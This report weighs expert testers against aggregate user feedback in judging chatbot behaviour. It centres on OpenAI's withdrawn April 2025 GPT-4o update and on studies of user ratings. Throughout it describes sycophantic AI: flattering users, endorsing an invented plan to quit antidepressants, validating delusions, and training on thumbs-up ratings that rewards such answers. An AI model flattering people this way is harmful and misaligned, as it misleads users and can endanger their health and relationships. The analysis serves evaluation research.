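# Expert judgement and user feedback in evaluating AI behaviour: which should count for more

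## Two kinds of evidence about how an AI system behaves

Companies that build AI chatbots have two main ways of learning how a new version treats the people who talk to it. They can have skilled people spend time with it and report what they notice, or they can give it to a sample of ordinary users and count what those users like. Developers rely on human judgement because automated tests with fixed answers, which work well for arithmetic, work much less well for deciding whether a chatbot flatters, lectures or gives bad advice to somebody in distress. *Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 people who build products on language models, the technology behind chatbots. Twelve described starting with informal hands-on checks, 17 collected feedback from users, and 15 worked with experts in the product's field.

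The difficulty comes when expert judgement and user feedback disagree. Suppose users who tried a new version of a model prefer it to the old one, but several testers who spent days with it think something is wrong, though they struggle to say what. The company must then decide whether to release it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, faced roughly this choice in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, which it released and withdrew within days. The right decision depends on what each group can know and on what it would mean for one group to count for more.

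### How ratings enter training and release

A chatbot starts as a model trained to predict text from a large body of writing. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, and after that uses reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the company's written standard, and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals affect how the model behaves.

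People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers train a second model, a reward model, to predict the score that people would give. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe one that Meta, the owner of Facebook, built for its own chatbot. They took a million examples from real conversations, some of which had earned a heart emoji from the user, and trained a model to estimate the chance that a given answer would earn one. That estimate became a training signal beside two others, for helpfulness and safety, which came from paid annotators following written guidelines. (Han and colleagues call these annotators experts. They need not be qualified in medicine or law, or practised in probing models.)

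OpenAI's checks before a release include automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on sessions that staff call "vibe checks", and finally a trial with a small number of users.

Developers can use user ratings twice, first to train an AI system and then to measure its success in a trial. If users reward a fault, training on their ratings makes the fault more common, and the fault then raises the system's score in the trial. A good trial result is therefore weak evidence that the system is free of such faults, because the trial relies on the same judgement that helped produce them.

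### Testers, experts and users

A trained tester is practised in probing AI models and familiar with how the developer wants them to behave. OpenAI's testers are experienced model designers who know the company's written standard by heart, though the company admits that their work also involves "an element of judgment and taste". A domain expert, such as a psychiatrist judging replies about suicide, is qualified in the field that the answer concerns. "Expert judgement" here covers the assessments of both, although the tester may know no medicine and the psychiatrist may never have used a chatbot. An ordinary user judges an answer by whether it served their own purpose.

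People other than testers also judge models by impression. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 people and found that 82 per cent had tried out models informally on their own tasks. The respondents were volunteers from social media, and nearly half were AI specialists, so the figure cannot be generalised to the public. Still, it shows that giving testers' judgements extra weight requires a better reason than their having an impression of a model. The two possible reasons are that they have compared many versions over a long time and that they know an explicit standard.

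An invented example shows how the three differ. A man tells a chatbot that he has taken an antidepressant for two years, feels well and wants to stop. The chatbot congratulates him on taking charge of his health, tells him he knows his body better than any doctor, and suggests halving the dose for a week and then quitting. He is pleased and gives the reply a thumbs-up.

He knows whether the reply answered his question, whether he could follow it, and whether it addressed his reasons, which may include side effects he didn't mention. He probably cannot judge whether a week is long enough, and he presses the button before his body has had time to react.

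A trained tester would spot the flattery at once and recognise a breach of the rules. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published standard for model behaviour, tells the assistant to give medical information but not definitive advice that is best left to a licensed professional. It rules out recommending specific treatments or medication in conversations about mental health. It also tells the assistant to help users and not to flatter them. The tester can then vary the question to see whether the model praises every plan or only this one. The tester is not qualified to judge whether the dosing schedule is dangerous.

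That is the psychiatrist's question. She knows that stopping an antidepressant too fast can bring withdrawal symptoms and that relapse is a risk, and she would want to know about earlier episodes, which neither the man nor the chatbot mentioned. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) compared the criteria that domain experts, lay users and language models wrote for judging answers in nutrition and mathematics teaching. The experts likewise went well beyond the prompt, drawing on professional knowledge and the needs of the user they imagined. *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), which covers dietetics and mental health, adds that lay users may rank answers by different criteria from experts, and that developers have tuned many large models on lay preferences. But the psychiatrist has not examined the man, and she cannot tell from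 one transcript whether the new version gives such advice more often than the old one did.

### Ratings, trials and reports

Aggregate user feedback means statistics over many users, and its different forms measure different things. A thumbs-up or a heart records a user's reaction to one answer within seconds of reading it. In a side-by-side comparison, the user picks one of two answers. Usage figures record how much people talk to the chatbot, and retention records whether they come back days or weeks later, for whatever reason.

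Han and colleagues report that users gave hearts to only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages, clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often at the friendly close of a conversation. The average therefore depends heavily on certain users in certain moods. Users whose share of hearts on their first day was ten percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. This is a correlation, and it does not show whether the people who came back were better off for doing so.

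An A/B test gives the new version to randomly chosen users while the rest keep the old one. Because the assignment is random, a difference in reactions too large to be luck must come from the version. Han and colleagues tested three versions, each answering at least a million prompts. The version trained most heavily on hearts received 28 per cent more of them than the baseline. At one heart per thousand messages, a million messages yield about a thousand hearts. Luck would move that count by about thirty if the reactions were independent, so it cannot plausibly explain an extra 280. The great strength of aggregate feedback is that it can detect such differences reliably, and no panel of testers can match it in this. But the test cannot show why users pressed the heart, or whether they should have.

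User reports are a different kind of evidence, in which one user describes a specific fault, such as the chatbot inventing a court case or telling the user to stop taking their tablets. A developer can check a lawyer's complaint about an invented case by looking the case up, without needing statistics. A thumbs-down doesn't identify a fault to check. A practitioner in legal research told van der Maden and colleagues that simple signals "cannot reveal which failure occurred". Some teams add a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction, which makes a rating somewhat more like a report.

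This distinction matters for the whole dispute. A man might give a thumbs-up to advice to stop taking his tablets, follow it, and write in two weeks later to say he feels terrible. The average rating still includes his thumbs-up, but someone who wants expert judgement to count for more than average ratings has no reason to discount his later report.

### Four meanings of "outweigh"

"Experts should outweigh users" can mean at least four things, and people who agree on the slogan may want different decisions.

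It can mean a larger weight in an average. Let *E* be the experts' verdict on the new version compared with the old, and *U* the users' verdict, each running from −1 (much worse) to +1 (much better). Let *w* be the experts' weight. The company releases the new version if

*wE* + (1 − *w*)*U* > 0.

If *w* is 0.75, experts count three times as much as users. When the experts are mildly uneasy (*E* = −0.2) and the users are delighted (*U* = +0.8), the sum is −0.15 + 0.20 = +0.05, so the version is released despite the experts' unease and greater weight. Vague unease from testers is likely to enter such a formula as a small number, however serious the fault behind it turns out to be.

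Counting for more can mean having the deciding vote in a conflict. Whenever *E* and *U* have opposite signs, the company follows *E*, whatever their sizes. It would therefore release a version that experts prefer and users dislike, as well as reject one that users prefer and experts dislike.

A veto is a narrower power that lets experts block a release until someone resolves their concern, but not push an unpopular version through. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised something similar, saying it would block launches on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. User ratings can also be used to block a release. Han and colleagues propose using their heart-predicting model to stop any version that is predicted to earn fewer hearts, alongside separate checks for safety and factual accuracy.

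It can also mean priority on some questions only. On the antidepressant reply, the psychiatrist would have the last word on the dosing schedule, the tester on whether the model flatters, and the user on whether the reply was clear. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a similar division in how its models should treat instructions. A model may pick up a user's preferences on tone from context, but only an explicit instruction can change its defaults on truthfulness.

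Evaluators can also give impressions no formal weight. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, included a section of staff impressions in its April 2026 system card (a safety and capability report) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company asked readers to treat them as illustrative, not as evidence for or against the formal evaluations. The section was an experiment for a model without a public release, so it may be weak evidence of how the company's staff weigh impressions among themselves.

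### The argument for experts

The case for giving expert judgement more weight rests on four premises:

1. Users' ratings miss some faults, or reward them.
2. Trained testers and domain experts can perceive those faults.
3. Their judgements are reliable enough to act on.
4. The standard they apply is the right one.

The argument needs all four, and for the same fault. Testers who reliably notice clumsy phrasing are no help against bad medical advice.

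The claim about ratings can be tested. A developer could plant a known fault in one version, give that version to half the users in a trial, and compare the two groups' ratings. If ratings fell roughly in line with the harm, the claim would be false for that fault and testers would add little. The claim would be partly refuted if quick ratings missed the fault but slower measures caught it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the withdrawn update, points toward this second result. It blames too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. If that diagnosis is right, the remedy is better user statistics, and the case for experts is weaker.

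The natural check on perception is a blind comparison, in which testers talk to the old and new versions without knowing which is which and say which one has the fault. If they do no better than guessing, the premise fails. It also fails if they can detect only that something has changed, because people who have spent months with one version will find the next one odd even if it has no fault.

Reliability requires that different experts reach similar verdicts on the same material and that the faults they report are usually real. Near-random agreement would defeat the premise, and frequent false alarms could too, even if testers catch most real faults. As a made-up example, suppose that one new version in ten has a serious fault, and that testers flag 90 per cent of the faulty versions but also 30 per cent of the sound ones. Out of 100 versions they flag 9 faulty ones and 27 sound ones, so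 three flags in four are mistaken. That may well be reliable enough if a flag only leads to another week of testing. If a flag cancels the release, the fault would have to be very harmful to justify cancelling so many sound versions. How much reliability the argument needs therefore depends on what "outweigh" means.

The premise about the standard is the hardest to test, because no measurement settles it alone. A practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues about sessions in which a system did something only roughly related to the request. The technical staff saw a bug, but the user was delighted to have got what they wanted. Both saw the same behaviour and judged it by different standards. Han and colleagues make a more general point, that annotators who follow guidelines express preferences that researchers defined, while real users often have other goals. OpenAI concedes that deciding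 what is helpful and safe involves value judgements that intelligence alone cannot settle, and gives this as one reason for publishing its standard where outsiders can dispute it.

Evidence that users still prefer the version the experts reject, even when they know what the experts know, would count against this premise. The psychiatrist's judgement would probably pass that test, since the man wants to stay well as much as she wants him to. The tester's objection to the congratulations is more likely to fail it. If the man learned that the chatbot praises everyone's plans and still wanted the praise, the tester would need a better reason to object than the rulebook.

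## The ChatGPT update that testers doubted and users liked

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since May 2024 without changing its name. One update, fully rolled out on 25 April, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It agreed with people, flattered them and validated their feelings, sacrificing the truth or their own interests. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later, and on 2 May it published a long account of how the release had come about. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, compared the account to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

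### How the update passed its checks

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. The feedback change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

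Some invented numbers show how an added signal can do this. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.3 lower than a plain one on the primary signal and 0.5 higher on the thumbs signal. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the flattering answer's total differs from the plain one's by

0.9 × (−0.3) + 0.1 × 0.5 = −0.22,

and training makes flattery rarer. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 the difference is −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02, and training makes flattery more common. The primary signal still penalises flattery as much as before, and it still has the larger weight.

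The thumbs signal is still the most likely cause, but other things may have contributed. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In a post included in VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin blamed the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. Comparing the update with an otherwise identical version trained without the thumbs signal would settle the question, but OpenAI's account includes no such comparison.

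The fullest outside account of the release is a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions and ran A/B tests on the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. One version, which staff called HH, stood out. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

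OpenAI's automated tests on fixed prompts also looked good. They covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, among other things. The safety evaluations, which could block a release, dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide. No release test measured sycophancy. The company was studying emotional reliance at the time but hadn't yet included that research in its release process.

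OpenAI could have avoided this gap. Its written standard already prohibited flattery, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022.

### Whether OpenAI ignored its experts

Summaries usually say that it did, including Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* says the responsible team warned against the release. Both pieces make stronger claims than the accounts they retell.

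By OpenAI's account, some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. OpenAI considered whether to hold back an update with good evaluations and A/B results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because users who had tried the model liked it, and it now calls that the wrong decision.

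Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a sharper warning. They report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found that HH tried too hard to keep the conversation going and validated the user too much. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss this problem of sycophancy. If this account is right, the testers had identified the problem before the release.

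The two versions may be compatible, since employees could have discussed the problem on Slack without explicitly flagging it in a test report. The employees spoke to reporters after everyone had learned what was wrong with HH, and could easily have remembered a vague unease as a diagnosis. OpenAI wrote within days of the event, but it had an obvious interest in saying that nobody had identified the problem. The difference matters a good deal for the argument about expert judgement, because the testers perceived the fault itself in the Times version but may have noticed only that the model had changed if OpenAI's version is accurate.

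The testers were trained and had a background in designing models, and OpenAI mentions no clinician in its account of the hands-on checks. Their remarks were about style, which fits that background. OpenAI later listed different harms: the update validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, with possible consequences for mental health. A psychiatrist is qualified to judge harms like these, so the episode is some evidence about trained testers but almost none about domain experts.

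Willison thought the company's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on checks. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, is more forgiving. He estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before release, nearly all of them favourable. He argues that because researchers build their careers on improving measurable scores, they trust numbers over gut feelings and easily come to believe that their numbers cover everything. He is also impressed that such failures don't happen more often, given how little the laboratories know about their own models.

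Giving testers more weight, as Willison's criticism suggests, might not have changed the decision by itself, because "slightly off" is a mild complaint. In the weighted formula described earlier, users' strong enthusiasm outweighed experts' mild unease even when experts counted three times as much. OpenAI lacked an explanation for the unease. Mowshowitz argues that a company which doesn't know why its testers are uneasy has to find out before it launches. Here, running a sycophancy test while the update waited would have been an easy way to investigate.

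### Who exposed the fault

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. That day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. He also posted "yeah it glazes too much" ("glaze" is slang for "flatter") and promised a fix. PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's latest build is such a pathological ass-kisser* (2025) reproduces the post with its date. Complaints spread over the weekend. On Sunday Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic and annoying, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

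OpenAI doesn't say in its account how much the public outcry contributed to the withdrawal. It says it monitored "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback" for two days, after which the problem was clear. But in its first statement it thanked everyone who had spoken up, and contemporary reports make it hard to believe that the outcry was incidental. *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (The Decoder, 2025) describes a wave of complaints on social media before Altman's concession. The complaints probably hastened the withdrawal. It is unknown whether internal monitoring alone would have led OpenAI to withdraw the update, or how soon.

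Many of the people who complained were unusual users. VentureBeat named Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, and the head of the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the best-known examples came from people who were deliberately probing the model, as trained testers do. In the most alarming one, somebody tells ChatGPT that they have stopped their medication and left their family, who they said were sending radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answers that it is proud of them. PC Gamer reports this as something a user told the model, but VentureBeat identifies it as an example prompt from an account that often criticises AI. Another person, writing in deliberately misspelt English, asked ChatGPT to estimate his IQ and got an answer of 130 to 145.

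Other users described ordinary use. One wrote that ChatGPT had been giving decent advice to a friend with relationship troubles, but now agreed with every negative thought and told the friend to break up. This is a user report in the sense used earlier. Aggregate feedback favoured the update, but user reports helped to get it withdrawn, so the case doesn't simply show that experts were right and users were wrong. Testers' vague impressions and users' specific descriptions both pointed to a fault that the averages did not show.

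Some users had noticed it sooner. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's 'Annoying' Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* (2025) reproduces a post from 18 April, a week before the release, in which a user calls ChatGPT the biggest suck-up he has ever met. Al-Sibai's *Tone Shift* refers to weeks of such complaints. They must have been about earlier versions, which fits Altman's remark that more than one update was to blame.

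Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI rolled HH back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, which was also sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The same investigation found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Those cases don't measure the harm done by HH, because it was in general use for only a few days.

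*Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who compared HH to New Coke, the sweeter recipe that beat the old one in taste tests in the 1980s and then provoked a customer backlash. She suggested that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that people come to hate flattery when it is everywhere. This explains how HH could do well in A/B tests and badly after release. It fits less well with the reported rise in daily returns, because people who are sick of a chatbot should come back to it less.

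Another possibility is that the trial accurately measured what the average user liked. OpenAI's account includes no ratings from after the launch, so most people may have kept liking HH while a vocal minority objected. Lambert wonders whether the update was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the results of a larger or longer trial of the same kind would have favoured it again.

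### What one remembered success can prove

The April 2025 update showed that a model can do well in automated tests and an A/B test and still have a serious fault in its behaviour. It is much weaker evidence that testers deserve more trust, because that depends on what happened with other updates.

| | Update proved faulty | Update proved sound |
|---|---|---|
| Testers were uneasy | April 2025 | No published count |
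| Testers were content | Possibly March 2025 | No published count |

A tester's unease is informative only if it is more common before faulty updates than before sound ones. In the earlier made-up case, one version in ten was faulty and testers caught 90 per cent of those. If they were also uneasy about 10 per cent of the sound versions, their unease would raise the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to 50 per cent. If they were uneasy about 60 per cent of the sound versions, it would raise the chance only to about 14 per cent. Even a tester who complained about every new version would have been right in April. What happened then is equally likely at either false-alarm rate, so it can't show how informative the testers' unease was.

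Unease among testers is probably common. Lambert writes that odd-feeling models turn up often in AI development, and that people judging one can talk themselves into either verdict. The number of testers also matters, but OpenAI says only that "some" of them felt something was off. If ten testers each have a 10 per cent chance of disliking a sound version, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one dislikes it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. On those figures, a company that released updates only when every tester was comfortable would hold back about two-thirds of the sound ones.

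The case is also famous because the testers were right. If HH had turned out well, OpenAI would have had no reason to publish an account of the decision, and nobody outside the company would know that some testers had doubted it. The same may be true of other updates. The March update may belong in the table as a miss, since it was sycophantic and OpenAI released it, but what testers thought of it is not public.

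OpenAI could fill in much of the table from its own files. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, asks the company for similar information: what internal reports of sycophancy exist, including those from expert testers, and what it did about them. It also asks who authorised the April release.

### What OpenAI promised and what followed

In the account of 2 May OpenAI undertook:

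- to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, on the strength of proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good;
- to give spot checks and hands-on testing more weight in the final decision;
- to add sycophancy tests to the release process, and to improve its other automated tests and its A/B experiments;
- to evaluate better whether models follow its written standard;
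- to run, in some cases, an opt-in "alpha" phase in which interested users give direct feedback before launch;
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

In the alpha phase, users would describe faults to OpenAI before a release. The April trial had lacked such descriptions.

Three months later, in August, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that the company had scored the model's answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of real answers from early A/B tests, and found 69 per cent less of it among free users and 75 per cent less among paying ones. The A/B tests could now detect whether the model was flattering people, whereas in April they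 could only show whether people liked it.

These are the company's own figures, and a model trained on a sycophancy score should be expected to do well on a similar one. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an outside audit of chatbot interfaces, also found that GPT-5 in ChatGPT was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and pushed back more. But GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn, and sycophancy remained more common than pushback. The audit's October tests of GPT-5 through its programming interface also showed a complete reversal of the behaviour another group had measured in August, so a good score at launch may not describe the product for long.

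For an October update, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts and built new tests of emotional reliance and of conversations with people who show signs of delusion or mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company also ran the tests on the August version, which gave acceptable answers in 27 per cent of the mental health cases and 51 per cent of the reliance cases. The October version scored 93 and 98 per cent. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its models handled badly, so the August scores do not represent ordinary conversations. But it had released the August version without either test, even though it had already added one for the closely related fault in its April update.

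Commercial pressure also continued. Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

Sycophancy is harder to track in some later documents. The safety chapters of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6* (2026) include simulated mental health conversations but no separate sycophancy test. *GPT-5.6* covers the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026. OpenAI may well still measure sycophancy internally, but readers of these two cards cannot tell whether the 2025 improvement has lasted.

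The August card also describes a decision similar to the one in April 2025. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable answers fell from 96.7 per cent for the previous default model to 90.1 per cent for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. OpenAI released the model anyway, because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable answers, and said that it would investigate the disparity. This time the trial counted bad answers, which is far better evidence of safety than counting approval. However, the simulated users were adversarial and may have exposed rare failures that a trial would need very many conversations to find. OpenAI had promised to be willing to block a launch despite good A/B results, but evidently it can still choose to go ahead.

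Outsiders will find it harder to tell whether testers can now stop a release on an impression alone, because the public may never hear about a blocked launch. They can, however, test the models that are released. *FIGS* (2026) put eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, through 390 scenarios that invite sycophancy and 110 in which some validation is appropriate. With ordinary instructions the models were "often sycophantic but rarely cold". Of the failures that the graders cited, 94 per cent came after the first reply, so a test that scores only that reply would miss nearly all of them. An instruction to prioritise accuracy reduced sycophancy in every model, but in the scenarios that called for validation it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 0.9 to 25.5 per cent and GPT-6 Astra's from 0.9 to 15.5 per cent. A developer that tested only for sycophancy would have missed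 these added failures and recorded the change as an improvement.

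## What users reward when they rate an AI system

Users in OpenAI's April 2025 trial preferred the flattering update. But the update also changed the model's memory and training data, so they may have liked something else about it and tolerated the compliments. To find out whether users reward flattery, researchers have to vary it alone and randomly assign who gets it.

### Flattery in a controlled experiment

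*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most lifelike one, 800 people each recalled a real conflict, such as having left somebody out or interfered in another person's business, and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o, with one of two sets of standing instructions. An earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the wording. The sycophantic chatbot had to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the critical one as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

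In the other two experiments, with about 800 people each, participants read about one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and imagined themselves as the writer. The forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and GPT-4o had said the opposite. Participants read either GPT-4o's reply or a rewritten version that agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied how warm the reply sounded, and the other told some participants that a person had written it.

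The table gives the estimated difference that sycophancy made, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| | Real conflict, live chat | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, stated author varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +1.03 | +2.07 | +1.55 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −0.49 | −1.34 | −1.04 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.46 | +0.64 | +0.90 |
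| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.43 | +0.47 | +0.68 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.45 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| Willingness to ask the same adviser again | +0.61 | +0.83 | +0.96 |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation, or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the conflict, and 75 per cent of them apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply from the AI system, against 50 per cent after a sycophantic one. The sycophantic replies left people less willing to repair the relationship but earned better ratings.

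Participants rewarded the chatbot for telling them they were right, whether it did so warmly or flatly. Friendly wording had no significant effect on how they rated its quality or on their willingness to use it again. They trusted a reply less if they believed an AI system had written it, but this belief did not significantly change how far the reply swayed their judgement, so being wary of chatbots does not protect a user from flattery.

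The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. The gap in ratings may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as liking for praise. In the live chats, the critical chatbot also had to condemn whatever the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well and were right to mark it down. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because a forum had already found the writer at fault, and participants still gave higher marks to the reply that excused the writer.

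The preference is also modest. Cheng and colleagues' margin of error for the live chat implies that individual quality ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a random person from the sycophantic group would give a higher rating than a random person from the critical group about 59 times in 100. The reported percentages also imply that people still rated the chatbot at about 5 out of 7 after it had criticised them for eight rounds. An A/B test with thousands of ratings would still easily detect a 59 to 41 split, so a company that always released the winner would choose flattery almost every time.

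Cheng and colleagues checked that the sycophantic chatbot approved of users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. They also tested 11 models on 2,000 forum posts in which other users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases. On general requests for advice, the models endorsed the user's action 48 per cent more often than human advisers did, counting only the replies that explicitly took a side, typically fewer than a third of the total. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced many of the models. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, so the tendency existed before OpenAI's April 2025 update made it worse.

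*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports an experiment in which people chose among several response styles. A majority preferred the sycophantic style because it made them feel most understood, not because of the quality of its advice. A thumbs-up doesn't show which reason a user had. A developer could ask about the two separately, but this might only partly help, since Cheng's participants favoured the sycophantic replies when asked about quality.

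Feeling understood is valuable in itself, and a person who wants company after a bad day may not want advice. But the feeling can mislead people who treat it as information. *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for coping with stress, quotes a participant who got no new ideas from it but valued the confirmation "that there isn't something I'm missing". The participant may have been right, but a chatbot that validates everybody would have given the same confirmation to someone who was missing something.

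### Ratings of real conversations

People may rate a chatbot differently in an experiment than when they use it for their own purposes. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined real conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where the two lead researchers worked. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, the risk that a user would come to believe something false, let the chatbot make their moral judgements, or hand over a personal decision such as what to write to a partner. They used an AI model to classify the conversations so that nobody had to read them. In 1.5 million ordinary conversations, the most common severe problem was the risk of false beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

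The researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of risk, interactions with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up than average.

Sharma and colleagues then looked at conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already. Approval was still above average when a user had adopted a false belief, but far below average when a user had acted on a judgement or decision that wasn't really their own. They attribute the low ratings to regret, which users expressed in many of those conversations. Some had sent a message that the chatbot wrote for them and then felt that "it wasn't me". A user who has just accepted a conspiracy theory doesn't feel this regret, because they think the theory is true.

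Other changes of mind are probably just as hard to notice. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes three experiments in which people discussed political issues with chatbots. Talking to a sycophantic one made their attitudes more extreme. Few people would give a thumbs-down for that, since becoming surer of an opinion feels like learning something.

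The evidence from Claude is observational, and no user rated both the original answer and a more careful answer to the same question. People in long, emotional conversations may rate more generously. The pattern held across all the subject areas, so topic is unlikely to explain it, but differences between the people who have such conversations and other users might. The ratings also came only from users who chose to leave one, which most chatbot users rarely do.

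Average ratings can miss a severe fault because users like it, but they can also miss one that users hate if it is rare enough. Suppose users normally approve of 80 per cent of conversations, and a new version introduces a serious fault into one conversation in a thousand. If every affected user gives a thumbs-down, approval falls from 80 per cent to 79.92 per cent. With a million rated conversations for each version, the difference in approval typically varies by about 0.06 percentage points through chance alone, so a drop of 0.08 points would look like noise.

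Training a chatbot on such ratings might be expected to make it favour the same kinds of answers. Sharma and colleagues tested this on a preference model (the reward model described earlier). They had Claude write up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts, chosen because they tended to draw out disempowering replies, and selected the answer that the preference model scored highest. If the model favoured disempowering answers, they would be selected more often when there were more answers to choose from, but the rate neither rose nor fell substantially.

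Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones. The model didn't simply copy the preferences shown in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it didn't correct them either. The result is weak evidence because it comes from artificial prompts and a grader that the researchers describe as noisy. Still, it fits the worked example of the April update, where the outcome depended on the weights.

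### Leaderboards built on users' choices

Users' preferences also determine public rankings of AI models. On Chatbot Arena, which started in 2023 with academic backing, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. Hiding the names stops people from voting for a favourite company. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, explain how the votes become scores. The organisers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank players in sports and online games, which gives more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. On the usual scale, a model that leads another by *d* points should win a share of their contests equal to

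1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 100 points means winning 64 per cent of the time, and a lead of 17 points means winning 52 per cent.

The formula converts preferences into points regardless of what people preferred or why. The 59 to 41 split in Cheng's live chats would translate to a lead of roughly 60 points if voters on the leaderboard had the same taste and discussed only their personal conflicts. They discuss many other things, so the real advantage from this kind of flattery must be smaller. But a developer that wants a high score also has reason to try other ways of pleasing voters who can't check an answer.

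Singh and colleagues found that the organisers allowed some companies to enter several unreleased models under false names and publish only the result they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

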